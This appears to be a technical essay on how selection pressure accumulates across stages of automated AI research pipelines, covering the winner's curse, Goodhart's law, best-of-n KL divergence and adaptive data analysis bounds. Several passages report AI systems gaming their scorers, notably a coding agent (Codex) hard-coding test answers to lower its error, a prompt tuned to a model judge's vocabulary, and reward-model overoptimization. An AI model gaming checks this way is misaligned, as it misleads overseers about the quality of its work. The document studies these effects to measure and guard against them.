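# Totalling Selection Pressure Across the Stages of an Automated Research Pipeline

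## The stages of an automated research pipeline and what selection does to a score

In an automated research pipeline, AI models propose research ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and choose among the results, with little human involvement. A candidate is any research output that the pipeline may keep or discard, such as an idea, a program or a training method. Most candidates are discarded. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an account of building one such system, cites a larger project called DeepScientist, which generated about 5,000 distinct ideas, 21 of which led to scientific innovations.

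A pipeline discards candidates based on a score. The scorer that supplies it can be a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers), a language model acting as judge, or a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences). When a pipeline keeps its high scorers, it keeps both good candidates and candidates that the scorer overrated. After several such steps, the surviving candidate's score is partly a result of the search that found it. The size of that part depends on the selection pressure, which is how strongly the procedure favours high-scoring candidates compared with the unselected output of the generator (the model that writes the candidates). Selection pressure is easy to calculate for a single round, but pipelines select many times, in different ways and with different scorers, and there is no agreed method for adding the rounds up.

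### Four kinds of stage

Filtering drops candidates that fall below a bar, usually before anyone spends computing time on them. Ranking puts candidates in order and keeps a fixed number from the top. Iterative refinement takes a good candidate, produces modified versions of it and continues from the best one. Final choice picks the one result the system reports.

*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, BRED, that has all four. In each round, a language model reads the record of earlier rounds and sets a goal, and further model calls draft up to six ideas for reaching it. A model prompted as a strict reviewer then gives each idea two marks between 0 and 1, one for feasibility (how likely the code is to run and yield a valid result) and one for grounding (whether the idea builds on a published technique). Of the ideas that get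 at least 0.4 on both, BRED runs the three to five most feasible, depending on the task. A new solution replaces the best so far, called the Champion, only if it beats the Champion's score. Many later rounds start from the Champion's code. BRED returns the Champion when the rounds run out or the controlling model decides to stop.

The reviewer's instructions forbid it to predict how much an idea will improve the results, so BRED's filter and ranking select for feasibility. Its refinement and final choice select on the task's own benchmark.

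One of BRED's four test tasks was to detect depression from recorded speech, using data on 188 people. Over nine rounds the system ran 44 candidates, 12 of which gave no valid score. The best of the rest, the Champion, reached 0.6019 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that gives both classes equal weight. That figure was the maximum over many candidates scored on the same data, so rather than report it as it stood, Wang and colleagues reran the winning code with five new random seeds that had played no part in the selection. The rerun scored 0.6164 ± 0.0166, which shows no drop. This is some reassurance that the original score was not just a lucky run, but new seeds cannot reveal whether the method happens to suit these particular recordings, since the 188 people were the same. For the other three tasks, Wang and colleagues followed the usual convention and reported the Champion's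 own score.

### Quality, error and Goodhart's law

A candidate's true quality is what the scorer is meant to measure and selection is meant to raise. For a training method, true quality might be how safe it makes a model, rather than how many items the model passes on one safety benchmark. Scorer error is a candidate's score minus its true quality, with both on the same scale. A method that scores 84 but has a true quality of 80 has an error of +4.

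Errors in a score have several sources. A benchmark has a limited number of items, and a candidate may happen to do unusually well on them. Training runs contain randomness. The scorer may also reward the wrong thing. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that raised a model judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at the actual task of identifying defects did not change. Wahi also points out that a scorer that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Errors can change which candidate is selected only if they differ between candidates.

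Selection can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Keeping a fraction *p* of them is log2(1/*p*) bits of selection, however good or bad the scorer is. Keeping half is one bit, keeping an eighth is three, and keeping 21 out of 5,000, as DeepScientist did, is about 7.9 if we treat that funnel as a single cut. OpenAI's post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law uses the same quantity to express how much optimization a procedure has done. Best-of-*n*, which draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, applies log2 *n* bits, or slightly less by OpenAI's exact formula.

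Goodhart's law is the general warning about selecting on an imperfect measure. It is usually taken to mean that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Charles Goodhart himself wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities, which he expected to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of goal-directed systems, follows Manheim and Garrabrant in separating four mechanisms behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the others (extremal, causal and adversarial), the link between measure and goal changes or breaks under pressure.

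*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the harsher sort. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, ran a simple loop in which they changed a program, measured it, and kept the change if the score improved. The program had to identify which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy transcript of a recitation, and the score was a total of errors, so lower was better. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, but the Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, many of them answers to individual test rows.

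The researchers rebuilt the set-up with a separate held-back test set, told the agents about it, removed the expected answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorized answers and the tenfold gap both disappeared. On the held-back rows, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121, excluding one score component based on only two rows. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, the effect of each is unknown. Even so, Codex's original margin was mostly scorer error that the candidates had introduced and the keep-if-better rule had preserved.

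### The winner's curse in numbers

The winner's curse is the tendency of a selected candidate's score to overstate its true quality, even when no one games the score and the measurements are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyzed how it affects people choosing between investments or policies based on estimates. In their example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85 on average.

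In research the candidates do differ in quality, so the model needs two variables. Let a candidate's score be its true quality plus its error, and let the two be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores then have a variance of 2. Suppose one candidate scores 3. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores in general, so the best estimate is that they contributed equally to this score, 1.5 each. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for variables with mean zero is:

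expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error, however many candidates it beat. The number of candidates determines the size of the advantage, which is calculated from the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. This quantity has no simple exact formula. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists computed values up to *n* = 200. For larger *n*, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an accurate approximation, (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴. Because scores in the two-variable model have a standard deviation of √2, the winner's expected score is √2 times the expected maximum.

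| Candidates | Expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws | Winner's expected score | Winner's true quality (its error is the same size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Luck grows slowly. Going from 8 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the number of tries by 125 and the winner's error by about 2.3. (The shortcut √(2 ln *n*), which turns up often in this literature, is only an upper bound, and a poor one for small numbers: for 8 candidates it gives 2.04 where the true value is 1.42.)

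Selection also improves the result in this model. The top-scoring candidate of 100 has a true value 1.77 standard deviations above average, compared with zero for a blind pick and 2.51 for the choice of a perfect scorer. However, its reported score is twice its true value.

In the model, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selecting harder never lowers it. Gao and colleagues point out that their own experiments contradict this. As they selected harder on a reward model's score, true quality, approximated by a larger reward model, first rose and then fell, which well-behaved normal error cannot explain. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a matching theoretical result, that normal errors produce only a weak form of the law, whereas errors with thick tails can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scorers.

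For small test sets, an even split between quality and error seems to overstate quality's share. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, with four rewrites a round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Their formula for the overstatement multiplies the expected maximum, the standard deviation of the competing scores, and the share of their variance that comes from error. That share is one half in the equal-variance case. When Hu and Tang picked each round's best rewrite on 16 test items and checked it on others, its lead over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of the lead measured on the original 16. So in most of their settings, error accounted for more than half of the measured lead, and sometimes nearly all of it.

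Whole runs showed the same effect at a larger scale. When the test had 16 items, reused round after round, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when it had 256. A larger test has less random error, so selection inflates the score less.

The table does not account for the reuse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, observe that once test items guide a search, they are part of the search as well as a way to measure candidates. They distinguish the question of which candidate looked best on the items at hand from that of how well the output of such a search would do on fresh ones. Without a search, the two questions have the same answer. The table covers a single draw of independent candidates, not a loop whose tenth round builds on whatever happened to score well in the first nine.

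### A pipeline to add up

An invented pipeline with round numbers makes the difficulty concrete. Its purpose is to find a training method that makes a language model safer.

A model writes 1,024 proposals, and a second model, acting as judge, keeps 128 of them. The pipeline runs all 128, scores each on a 400-item safety benchmark and keeps the best 8. It then develops each of the 8 separately for 10 rounds. In each round, it writes 8 variants of the current method, scores them on the same benchmark and replaces the method with the best variant. At the end, it reports the highest-scoring of the 8 final methods.

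| Stage | Candidates in | Candidates kept | Scorer | Benchmark runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1,024 | 128 | model judge | 0 |
| Ranking | 128 | 8 | benchmark | 128 |
| Refinement | 8 variants per line per round | 1 per line per round | same benchmark | 8 × 10 × 8 = 640 |
| Final choice | 8 | 1 | same benchmark | 0 (the scores already exist) |

That makes 768 benchmark runs. The best variant replaces its parent even when it scores lower, unlike in BRED, where the Champion stays until something beats it. Always replacing the parent is simpler and makes every round a plain best-of-8.

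On a 400-item benchmark, the score of a method with a true pass rate of 80% has a standard error of 2 points from the limited number of items alone. If all 768 runs had independent errors of that size, about 17 of them would score more than 4 points too high. The errors are not independent, because every run uses the same 400 items and the variants of one parent resemble each other, and it is unclear how much this changes the figure.

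The reported method descends from one of 1,024 proposals, which is log2 1,024, or 10 bits, of selection. That figure leaves out the refinement, which discarded seven of every eight variants in each of ten rounds, or 3 bits a round. Along the winner's path, the filter contributed 3 bits, the ranking 4, the refinement 30 and the final choice 3, for a total of 40. There are five answers in circulation to whether the selection pressure behind the method is 10 bits, 40 bits or something that isn't measured in bits.

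- Pressure is the number of candidates passed over, in bits, and what remains to settle is which stages belong in the sum.
- Discarded candidates are beside the point, and the thing to count is how much the search has learned about the test data from scores, rankings and accept-or-reject decisions, because only through these can it fit itself to the benchmark.
- The useful total is an estimate, in benchmark points, of how much of the winning score is luck, given the number of trials and how independent they were.
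- The amount of selection matters less than the scorer's errors, so that 40 bits against an accurate scorer can do less damage than 10 against one with a blind spot.
- No formula is needed if the developers keep back one test on which no stage has selected, run the winner on it and see how far the score falls.

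## View one: count the candidates passed over

The simplest way to total the pressure is to ask how unlikely the reported method would have been without any selection. If only one in 1,000 of the generator's raw proposals would have done as well, the stages together selected as strongly as a single one-in-1,000 filter. The calculation requires only the number of candidates that entered and left each stage, which most pipelines already record. It doesn't require knowing how good the scorer is or what any candidate's true quality was.

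### Improbability as a measure of selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the theory and risks of AI, proposed the general idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and the probability of each one without any optimization. It adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. An outcome in the top millionth scores about 20 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since good searches produce very improbable outcomes. In Yudkowsky's example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

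In a research pipeline, the scorer ranks the candidates and the generator determines their distribution, so the number of bits of selection depends heavily on the generator. Suppose a strong model proposes a certain good training method once in 50 proposals and a weak model proposes it once in 50,000. Finding the same method takes under 6 bits of selection with the strong model and nearly 16 with the weak one. Yudkowsky similarly notes that people give little credit for a solution that is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it very hard.

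Alignment researchers also use "bits" to measure the size of a search. In *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart* (2019), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, Scott Garrabrant writes that he might say "*n* bits of optimization" to mean sampling 2ⁿ points and taking the best.

Yudkowsky's bits measure the outcome, whereas Garrabrant's measure the procedure that selected it. The two are usually close. For example, the winner of a best-of-1,024 selection has 10 bits on Garrabrant's measure and an average of 10.8 on Yudkowsky's. But a one-in-a-million method found on a single draw has 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure and none on Garrabrant's. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that his measure ignores the number of trials. Another suggested reserving "power" for the improbability of the result and "effort" or "pressure" for the work of searching. The procedure is what matters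 for totalling a pipeline, because it determines how many chances there were for the scorer's errors to decide the winner.

### Why the bits add up

Suppose the first stage keeps a fraction *p*₁ of the candidates, the next keeps *p*₂ of those, and so on through *k* stages. The fraction of the original pool that survives is the product of these, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

log2(1 / (*p*₁*p*₂…*pₖ*)) = log2(1/*p*₁) + log2(1/*p*₂) + … + log2(1/*pₖ*)

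For the invented pipeline without its refinement stage, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 bits, the same as for a single choice from 1,024 or for halving the pool ten times. This consistency is attractive in an accounting rule because developers can't make the selection pressure look weaker by describing a search as a series of small cuts.

The rule applies to a fixed pool from which each stage only discards candidates. The total is the same whichever stage discards them. Ten bits means that one proposal in 1,024 got through, but not that the survivor had the best benchmark score of 1,024, because 896 of the proposals never ran on the benchmark. Only 7 of the 10 bits were selection by benchmark score. Refinement adds new candidates, so the pool is no longer fixed, and how to count them is a separate problem.

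### Best-of-*n* as a KL divergence

The technical literature mostly uses KL divergence instead of a count. Selection makes some outputs more likely than they were under the generator and others less likely. KL divergence measures this change by dividing each output's probability after selection by its probability before, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the selected outputs.

The KL divergence gives the same result as the count in the simplest case, where a pipeline draws proposals until one clears a fixed bar. If a fraction *p* of raw proposals would clear the bar, selection makes each of those 1/*p* times as likely as before and the rest impossible. The logarithm of that ratio is log(1/*p*) for every selected output, so its average, the KL divergence, is also log(1/*p*). For a bar at the generator's top 1/1,024, this is exactly 10 bits.

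Best-of-*n* has no fixed bar, so it needs a short derivation. Replace each candidate's score with its percentile *u* among the generator's outputs, which makes *u* uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of *n* candidates lies below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. For an unselected candidate the density is 1 everywhere. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over winners gives:

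KL = E[ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹)] = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) E[ln *u*] = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The last step uses the fact that ln *u* averages −1/*n* over winners.

For *n* = 1,024 the formula gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. This is less than 10 bits because best-of-1,024 is less strict than a fixed bar that only the top 1/1,024 of candidates clear. A pool of 1,024 draws contains one candidate from that top 1/1,024 on average, but about 37% of pools contain none, and their winners fall below the bar. A fresh draw from the generator beats the winner of a best-of-1,024 about once in 1,025 tries, but beats a candidate that cleared the fixed bar only once in 2,048.

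Both figures are correct. The 10 bits compare picking the top member of a particular pool with picking a member at random. The 8.56 bits compare winners with the generator's output in general, ignoring which pool they came from, and dropping that information cannot increase a KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this step in one of its proofs.

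Unlike survival fractions measured in bits, KL divergences don't add across stages. Divide 1,024 candidates into 32 groups of 32, take the best of each group, and then take the best of the 32 group winners. The result is the best of all 1,024, which has a KL divergence of 8.56 bits. But the formula gives 3.60 bits for a best-of-32, and two of those make only 7.20. The sum is too low because the final round picks the candidates that the group round favoured most, so the group round contributes more to the final winner than to the average group winner. With survival fractions, the same tournament totals 5 + 5 = 10 bits. A pipeline's total KL divergence has to be calculated for the whole procedure.

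### When the formula overstates

For years, papers quoted ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact KL divergence of best-of-*n*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit. The formula gives 8.56 bits at *n* = 1,024 and keeps rising with *n*.

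The derivation above fails in this case because it assumes that no two candidates tie, and identical outputs do. How much the formula overstates depends on *ε*, the generator's probability of writing the winning output. If *nε* is far below 1, the pool is unlikely to contain the winner twice and the formula is close to the true value. If *nε* is far above 1, the gap grows roughly as ln(*nε*), without limit. Beirami and colleagues found that, with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples on prompts that allow little variety, such as "What is the capital of France?" Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker assumptions and showed that it becomes an equality when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

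Research proposals are long, so exact repeats should be rare, and 8.56 bits is probably about right for the invented pipeline if a candidate is a text. It may be too high if a candidate is a training method, since many differently worded proposals can describe the same one. Suppose the generator proposes a certain method once in every 100 drafts. Selection can raise the probability of that method by a factor of 100 at most, which is 6.6 bits, whether the pool holds a thousand drafts or a million. (Methods that are similar but not identical raise a harder question, which depends on how their scores move together.)

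### True quality plotted against KL

If KL divergence is a good measure of pressure, it should predict how selection affects true quality. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as scorers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each scorer in two ways, best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

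Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, they found that these curves fitted the gain in true quality:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

*α* reflects how fast quality improves at first, and *β* how strongly the scorer's faults then lower it. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The scorer's own figure kept rising roughly in proportion to *d*, though no simple formula fitted it well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested its prediction by running the experiment up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve still fitted.

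So for one method and one scorer, KL divergence worked as a measure of selection pressure. It also carried over between generators, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same KL. But it did not carry over between scorers, because larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so a KL that lowered true quality with a small scorer could still improve it with a large one.

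KL worked less well for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* both to improve true quality and to degrade it. Best-of-*n* stays close to the generator, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the last step produced, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also drift in ways that don't affect its score, which adds KL without adding pressure. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods, a point OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law also makes ("not all nats are equal"). When they plotted true quality against the score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

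Iterative refinement resembles reinforcement learning in that each round starts from the result of the last. The 30 bits along the winner's path through refinement may therefore not be comparable to the 10 bits from the other stages, in which case adding them would not give a meaningful total for the pipeline.

### What later work changed

A proof by Mroueh now supports the early rise in proportion to √KL. It shows that if the scores of unselected outputs have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, no selection method can raise the expected score by more than *σ*√(2KL), where *σ* is the standard deviation if the scores are normal. This limit depends only on the generator's output, so a better selection algorithm can't exceed it.

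The later fall does not always happen. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-*n*, expected true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall (the pattern Gao and colleagues had observed), or fall and then rise. Knowing *n* is not enough to tell which pattern a pipeline follows or how far away the turning point is. That requires measuring true quality on at least some of the outputs.

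Aouad and colleagues worked out how the useful amount of selection depends on the scorer's training data, for which the 2022 experiments had found no clean rule. A reward model with 70 billion parameters defined true quality, and the scorers, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, learned from as few as 600 or as many as 300,000 of its comparisons. For each scorer, the researchers tried values of *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest true quality reached. Their theory predicts that this peak grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest scorer, that curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training-set sizes, compared with 57.1% for growth in direct proportion to the data. (The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%.)

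In their model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes the logarithmic term, further selection can't raise the limit. The amount of selection worth doing therefore grows very slowly with data, and to make use of twice as many nats, a developer would have to roughly square the number of comparisons.

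Aouad and colleagues got the same scaling from a second procedure, an idealized form of reinforcement learning that weights each answer according to its score. But they applied it to the same 8,192 sampled answers per prompt and did not train a model, so the difference between sampling and training that Gao and colleagues found still needs explaining.

### Searches that do not sample

Garrabrant brought up best-of-2ⁿ because he doubted that it is a good stand-in for most optimization. David Manheim, his co-author on the four mechanisms, agrees in *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019). His main example is gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly makes whatever small change to a design most improves its score. It can reach designs that random sampling would practically never find, but it doesn't rank the alternatives, so it is unclear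 how many candidates it has passed over. One commenter on Garrabrant's question put the figure for training an image classifier between thousands and trillions of bits, a range too wide for bits to be a very useful measure here.

Manheim also argues that a long search is weak evidence of strong pressure, because the search may be inefficient. He uses Abram Demski's distinction between selection, which compares finished options, and control, which steers a single course as it goes. Best-of-2ⁿ is pure selection, and Manheim places gradient descent somewhere between the two. A commenter on his post concedes that optimization shouldn't be pictured as random search, but maintains that improbability still makes sense as a measure, which seems right to me.

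Garrabrant proposed testing whether the difference matters by matching candidates found by random sampling with equally scored candidates found by local search, then comparing their true quality. Candidates with equal scores are equally improbable on Yudkowsky's measure, so if only the number of bits mattered, their true quality should match too.

Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran a small version and posted the results under Garrabrant's question. A small neural network stood in for true quality, and a second network, trained on 50 points from the first, was the scorer. They sampled a million random points, then moved the same points uphill on the scorer with 50 steps of gradient descent. At nearly equal scores, the moved points had lower true quality than the sampled ones. When the pair trained the scorer to match the slopes of the true function instead of its values, the moved points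 had higher true quality. Best-of-100 sampling, which they ran as a check, gave the same true quality as plain sampling at equal scores. These are toy functions, but they show that equally improbable results can contain different amounts of error.

This objection does not affect the 10 bits in the invented pipeline, because filtering, ranking and final choice all select from finished candidates. It applies to refinement, where a model writes each new variant from the last winner.

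### Which errors got through

Even with plain sampling, a count of the candidates passed over does not describe the one selected. Wahi shows that distance from the generator cannot rank methods by how vulnerable they are to a faulty scorer. One method may move far from the generator into a region where the scorer is accurate, while another barely moves and settles on a nearby exploit. Manheim illustrates how little pressure some failures need with someone who, trying to fill a cup as full as possible, moves it next to a wall to catch more water and breaks it against the wall. The count can even be zero, as when a coding agent writes the test answers into its first program.

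A defender of the count can accept all of this and still use the count as an upper bound. Suppose one in 100,000 of the generator's proposals contains some trick that fools the benchmark. The pipeline can select such a proposal only if the pool contains one, and the chance of that is at most 1,024 in 100,000, or about 1%. This bound holds however the scorer behaves, even if it gives the trick full marks every time. It also covers flaws nobody has thought of, provided they are rare enough in the generator's raw output.

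Mroueh's inequality applies to errors as well as scores, so it gives a similar ceiling in benchmark points. If the errors of raw proposals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, a single choice from 1,024 can raise the winner's expected error above the average proposal's by at most √(2 × 5.93) = 3.44 standard deviations, or about 6.9 points. Thick-tailed errors would remove this guarantee, but not the 1% figure, which doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

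The 1% ceiling depends on the trick being rare. If one proposal in 100 contained it, the pool would hold about ten, and selection on a benchmark that rewarded the trick would almost certainly pick one of them. The ceiling also assumes that the generator wrote all 1,024 proposals before receiving any scores. Once a model writes new variants based on earlier results, it may produce the trick much more often than one time in 100,000, so multiplying the original rate by the number of candidates no longer gives a ceiling.

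## View two: count what the search learns from the test data

Counting discarded candidates works poorly once a model writes new candidates in response to earlier results. The second view instead totals the transcript, which is every score, ranking and accept-or-reject decision about the test data that reaches the search.

The two counts can differ greatly. Suppose an agent discards a million candidates using only its own training data, then gets one yes-or-no answer from the benchmark. It has received only one bit about the benchmark. Another agent runs a single candidate on 400 benchmark items and sees which ones the candidate failed. It has discarded nothing, but it now has up to 400 bits to use in writing its next candidate. The failure reports in the Quran-verse experiment revealed even more, because they included the expected answers.

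This view comes from adaptive data analysis, which studies what goes wrong when people choose later analyses based on earlier results from the same data. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) reviews the field's central finding that limiting the information earlier stages reveal also limits the bias in later ones.

### Counting the possible transcripts

Suppose someone chooses a method without looking at the benchmark, and its score is an average over *n* independently drawn items. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that this score differs by more than *ε* from the method's expected score on items drawn the same way is at most 2exp(−2*nε*²).

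Now let a search look at the test data, but only through a message that can take *M* different values. If the training data and random seeds are fixed, each message leads to one particular final method. The search can therefore report at most *M* methods, and that list doesn't depend on the test data. The chance that any method on it has an error above *ε* is at most *M* times the chance for one. Setting this equal to a small probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives the description-length bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

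error ≤ √(ln(2*M*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to use this argument for analyses with many steps. A transcript of *k* bits can take at most 2ᵏ values, so ln *M* is at most *k* ln 2. The formula includes neither the number of candidates nor anything about how the search works.

The bits add across stages because, if the first stage can return *M*₁ messages and the second can return *M*₂ after each of them, there are *M*₁*M*₂ possible transcripts. This holds even though the second stage depends on the first, since the count includes every branch the search might have taken. The total can be too high but not too low, unlike the sum of KL divergences, which was too low for the tournament in view one.

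### The invented pipeline

For the 400-item benchmark, setting *δ* = 0.05 makes the bound hold 95% of the time. For a single method chosen in advance, *M* = 1 and the bound is √(3.7/800), or 6.8 points.

Suppose the pipeline releases every score to the model that writes the candidates. A score is the number of items passed, from 0 to 400, so it can take 401 values and contains at most log2 401 = 8.65 bits. The 768 runs release up to 6,640 bits, or 4,603 nats. The bound is then √((4,603 + 3.7)/800) = 2.4, or 240 points. Because the scale ends at 100 points, the bound is useless here, as it is for any transcript longer than about 1,150 bits on a benchmark of this size.

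Suppose instead that the pipeline releases only its decisions.

| Stage | What the search finds out | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | nothing about the benchmark, which the judge never uses | 0 |
| Ranking | which 8 of 128 proposals survived (about 1.4 trillion possibilities) | 40.4 |
| Refinement | which of 8 variants won, in 10 rounds on each of 8 lines | 240 |
| Final choice | which of 8 methods won | 3 |
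| Total | | 283.4 |

This is 196.4 nats, and the bound is √((196.4 + 3.7)/800) = 0.50. Although this transcript is much shorter, the bound still allows an error of 50 points, so a method that scores 84 could have a true pass rate as low as 34. Lowering the bound to 5 points would take about 40,000 test items.

The 283 bits are the right count if the model that writes the variants can read the decisions from all eight lines. In the invented pipeline the lines run separately, so the reported method depends only on which of the 128 proposals it descends from (7 bits) and which variant won each of its own ten rounds (30 bits). The pipeline could therefore report 2³⁷ different methods, and the bound falls to 19 points. The 37 bits are the 40 bits from view one minus the filter's 3. The two views nearly agree as long as no information passes between the lines, but a shared log of results would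 raise the total to 283 bits.

The formula is not far from the worst case, even though a 50-point error sounds absurd for 283 bits. If a test has 400 yes-or-no questions with random answers, a search that learned all 400 answers could score 100% by memorizing them, but its accuracy on new questions would be 50%. That is an error of 50 points, and the formula gives 59 points for 400 bits.

### The average bias of a selected score

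The description-length bound limits how bad the error can be in all but an unlucky 5% of cases. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the average error instead. If the candidates' scores have errors with tails no thicker than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, then

average bias ≤ *σ*√(2*I*)

Here *I* is the mutual information, in nats, between which candidate is reported and the random errors in the scores. It measures how much knowing those errors would help someone guess the winner. The formula looks like Mroueh's limit, *σ*√(2KL), because mutual information is an average of KL divergences. There is one divergence for each possible winner, between the distribution of scores when that candidate wins and their overall distribution.

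When a search chooses among *N* fixed candidates, *I* can't exceed ln *N*, the most information that the choice of one candidate can carry. The bias is then at most *σ*√(2 ln *N*), which contains the same logarithm as view one. The survival fraction from view one also appears when a stage keeps the top *m*₀ of *m* candidates, since the survivors' average error is at most *σ*√(2 ln(*m*/*m*₀)). With *σ* at 2 points, the pipeline's ranking stage (8 kept out of 128) adds at most 4.7 points to the average survivor's score. For the 37 bits of selection behind the final method, the limit is about 14 points.

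*I* is often well below ln *N*. If one candidate is far better than the rest, it will win on almost any test set, so noise has little effect on which one is chosen. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates of which only one was truly better, and the bias shrank as that candidate's lead grew. A stage that selects on something unrelated to the errors adds nothing to *I*. The pipeline's first filter is such a stage, assuming the judge's opinions are independent of the chance errors on the 400 test items, so Russo and Zou's measure counts zero bits for it where view one counts 3.

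For a search with many steps, Russo and Zou proved that the total information is at most the sum of what each response adds to the responses before it. Repeating a question adds nothing. They suggest setting a limit on the information in advance and stopping once the search reaches it. Adding noise to the scores lets the search run longer before it reaches the limit. If the noise is as large as the benchmark's sampling error and both are normally distributed, a score contains at most half a bit, so 768 scores would release at most 384 bits instead of 6,640. The noise also makes it harder for the search to tell good candidates from bad.

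The bound can also be much too high. Russo and Zou give an example in which one candidate's score determines which of the others to report. The choice then depends completely on the test data, and *I* is as large as it can be, but the reported candidate's score is unbiased.

### What a search can do with scores

The difference between 6,640 and 283 bits matters in practice, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed with an attack on the leaderboards of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle gives each submission a public score on part of the test data and uses the rest for the final ranking. In the attack, a participant who knows nothing about the problem submits many sets of random answers to yes-or-no questions, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote on each question. Each set kept agrees with the hidden answers slightly more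 often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

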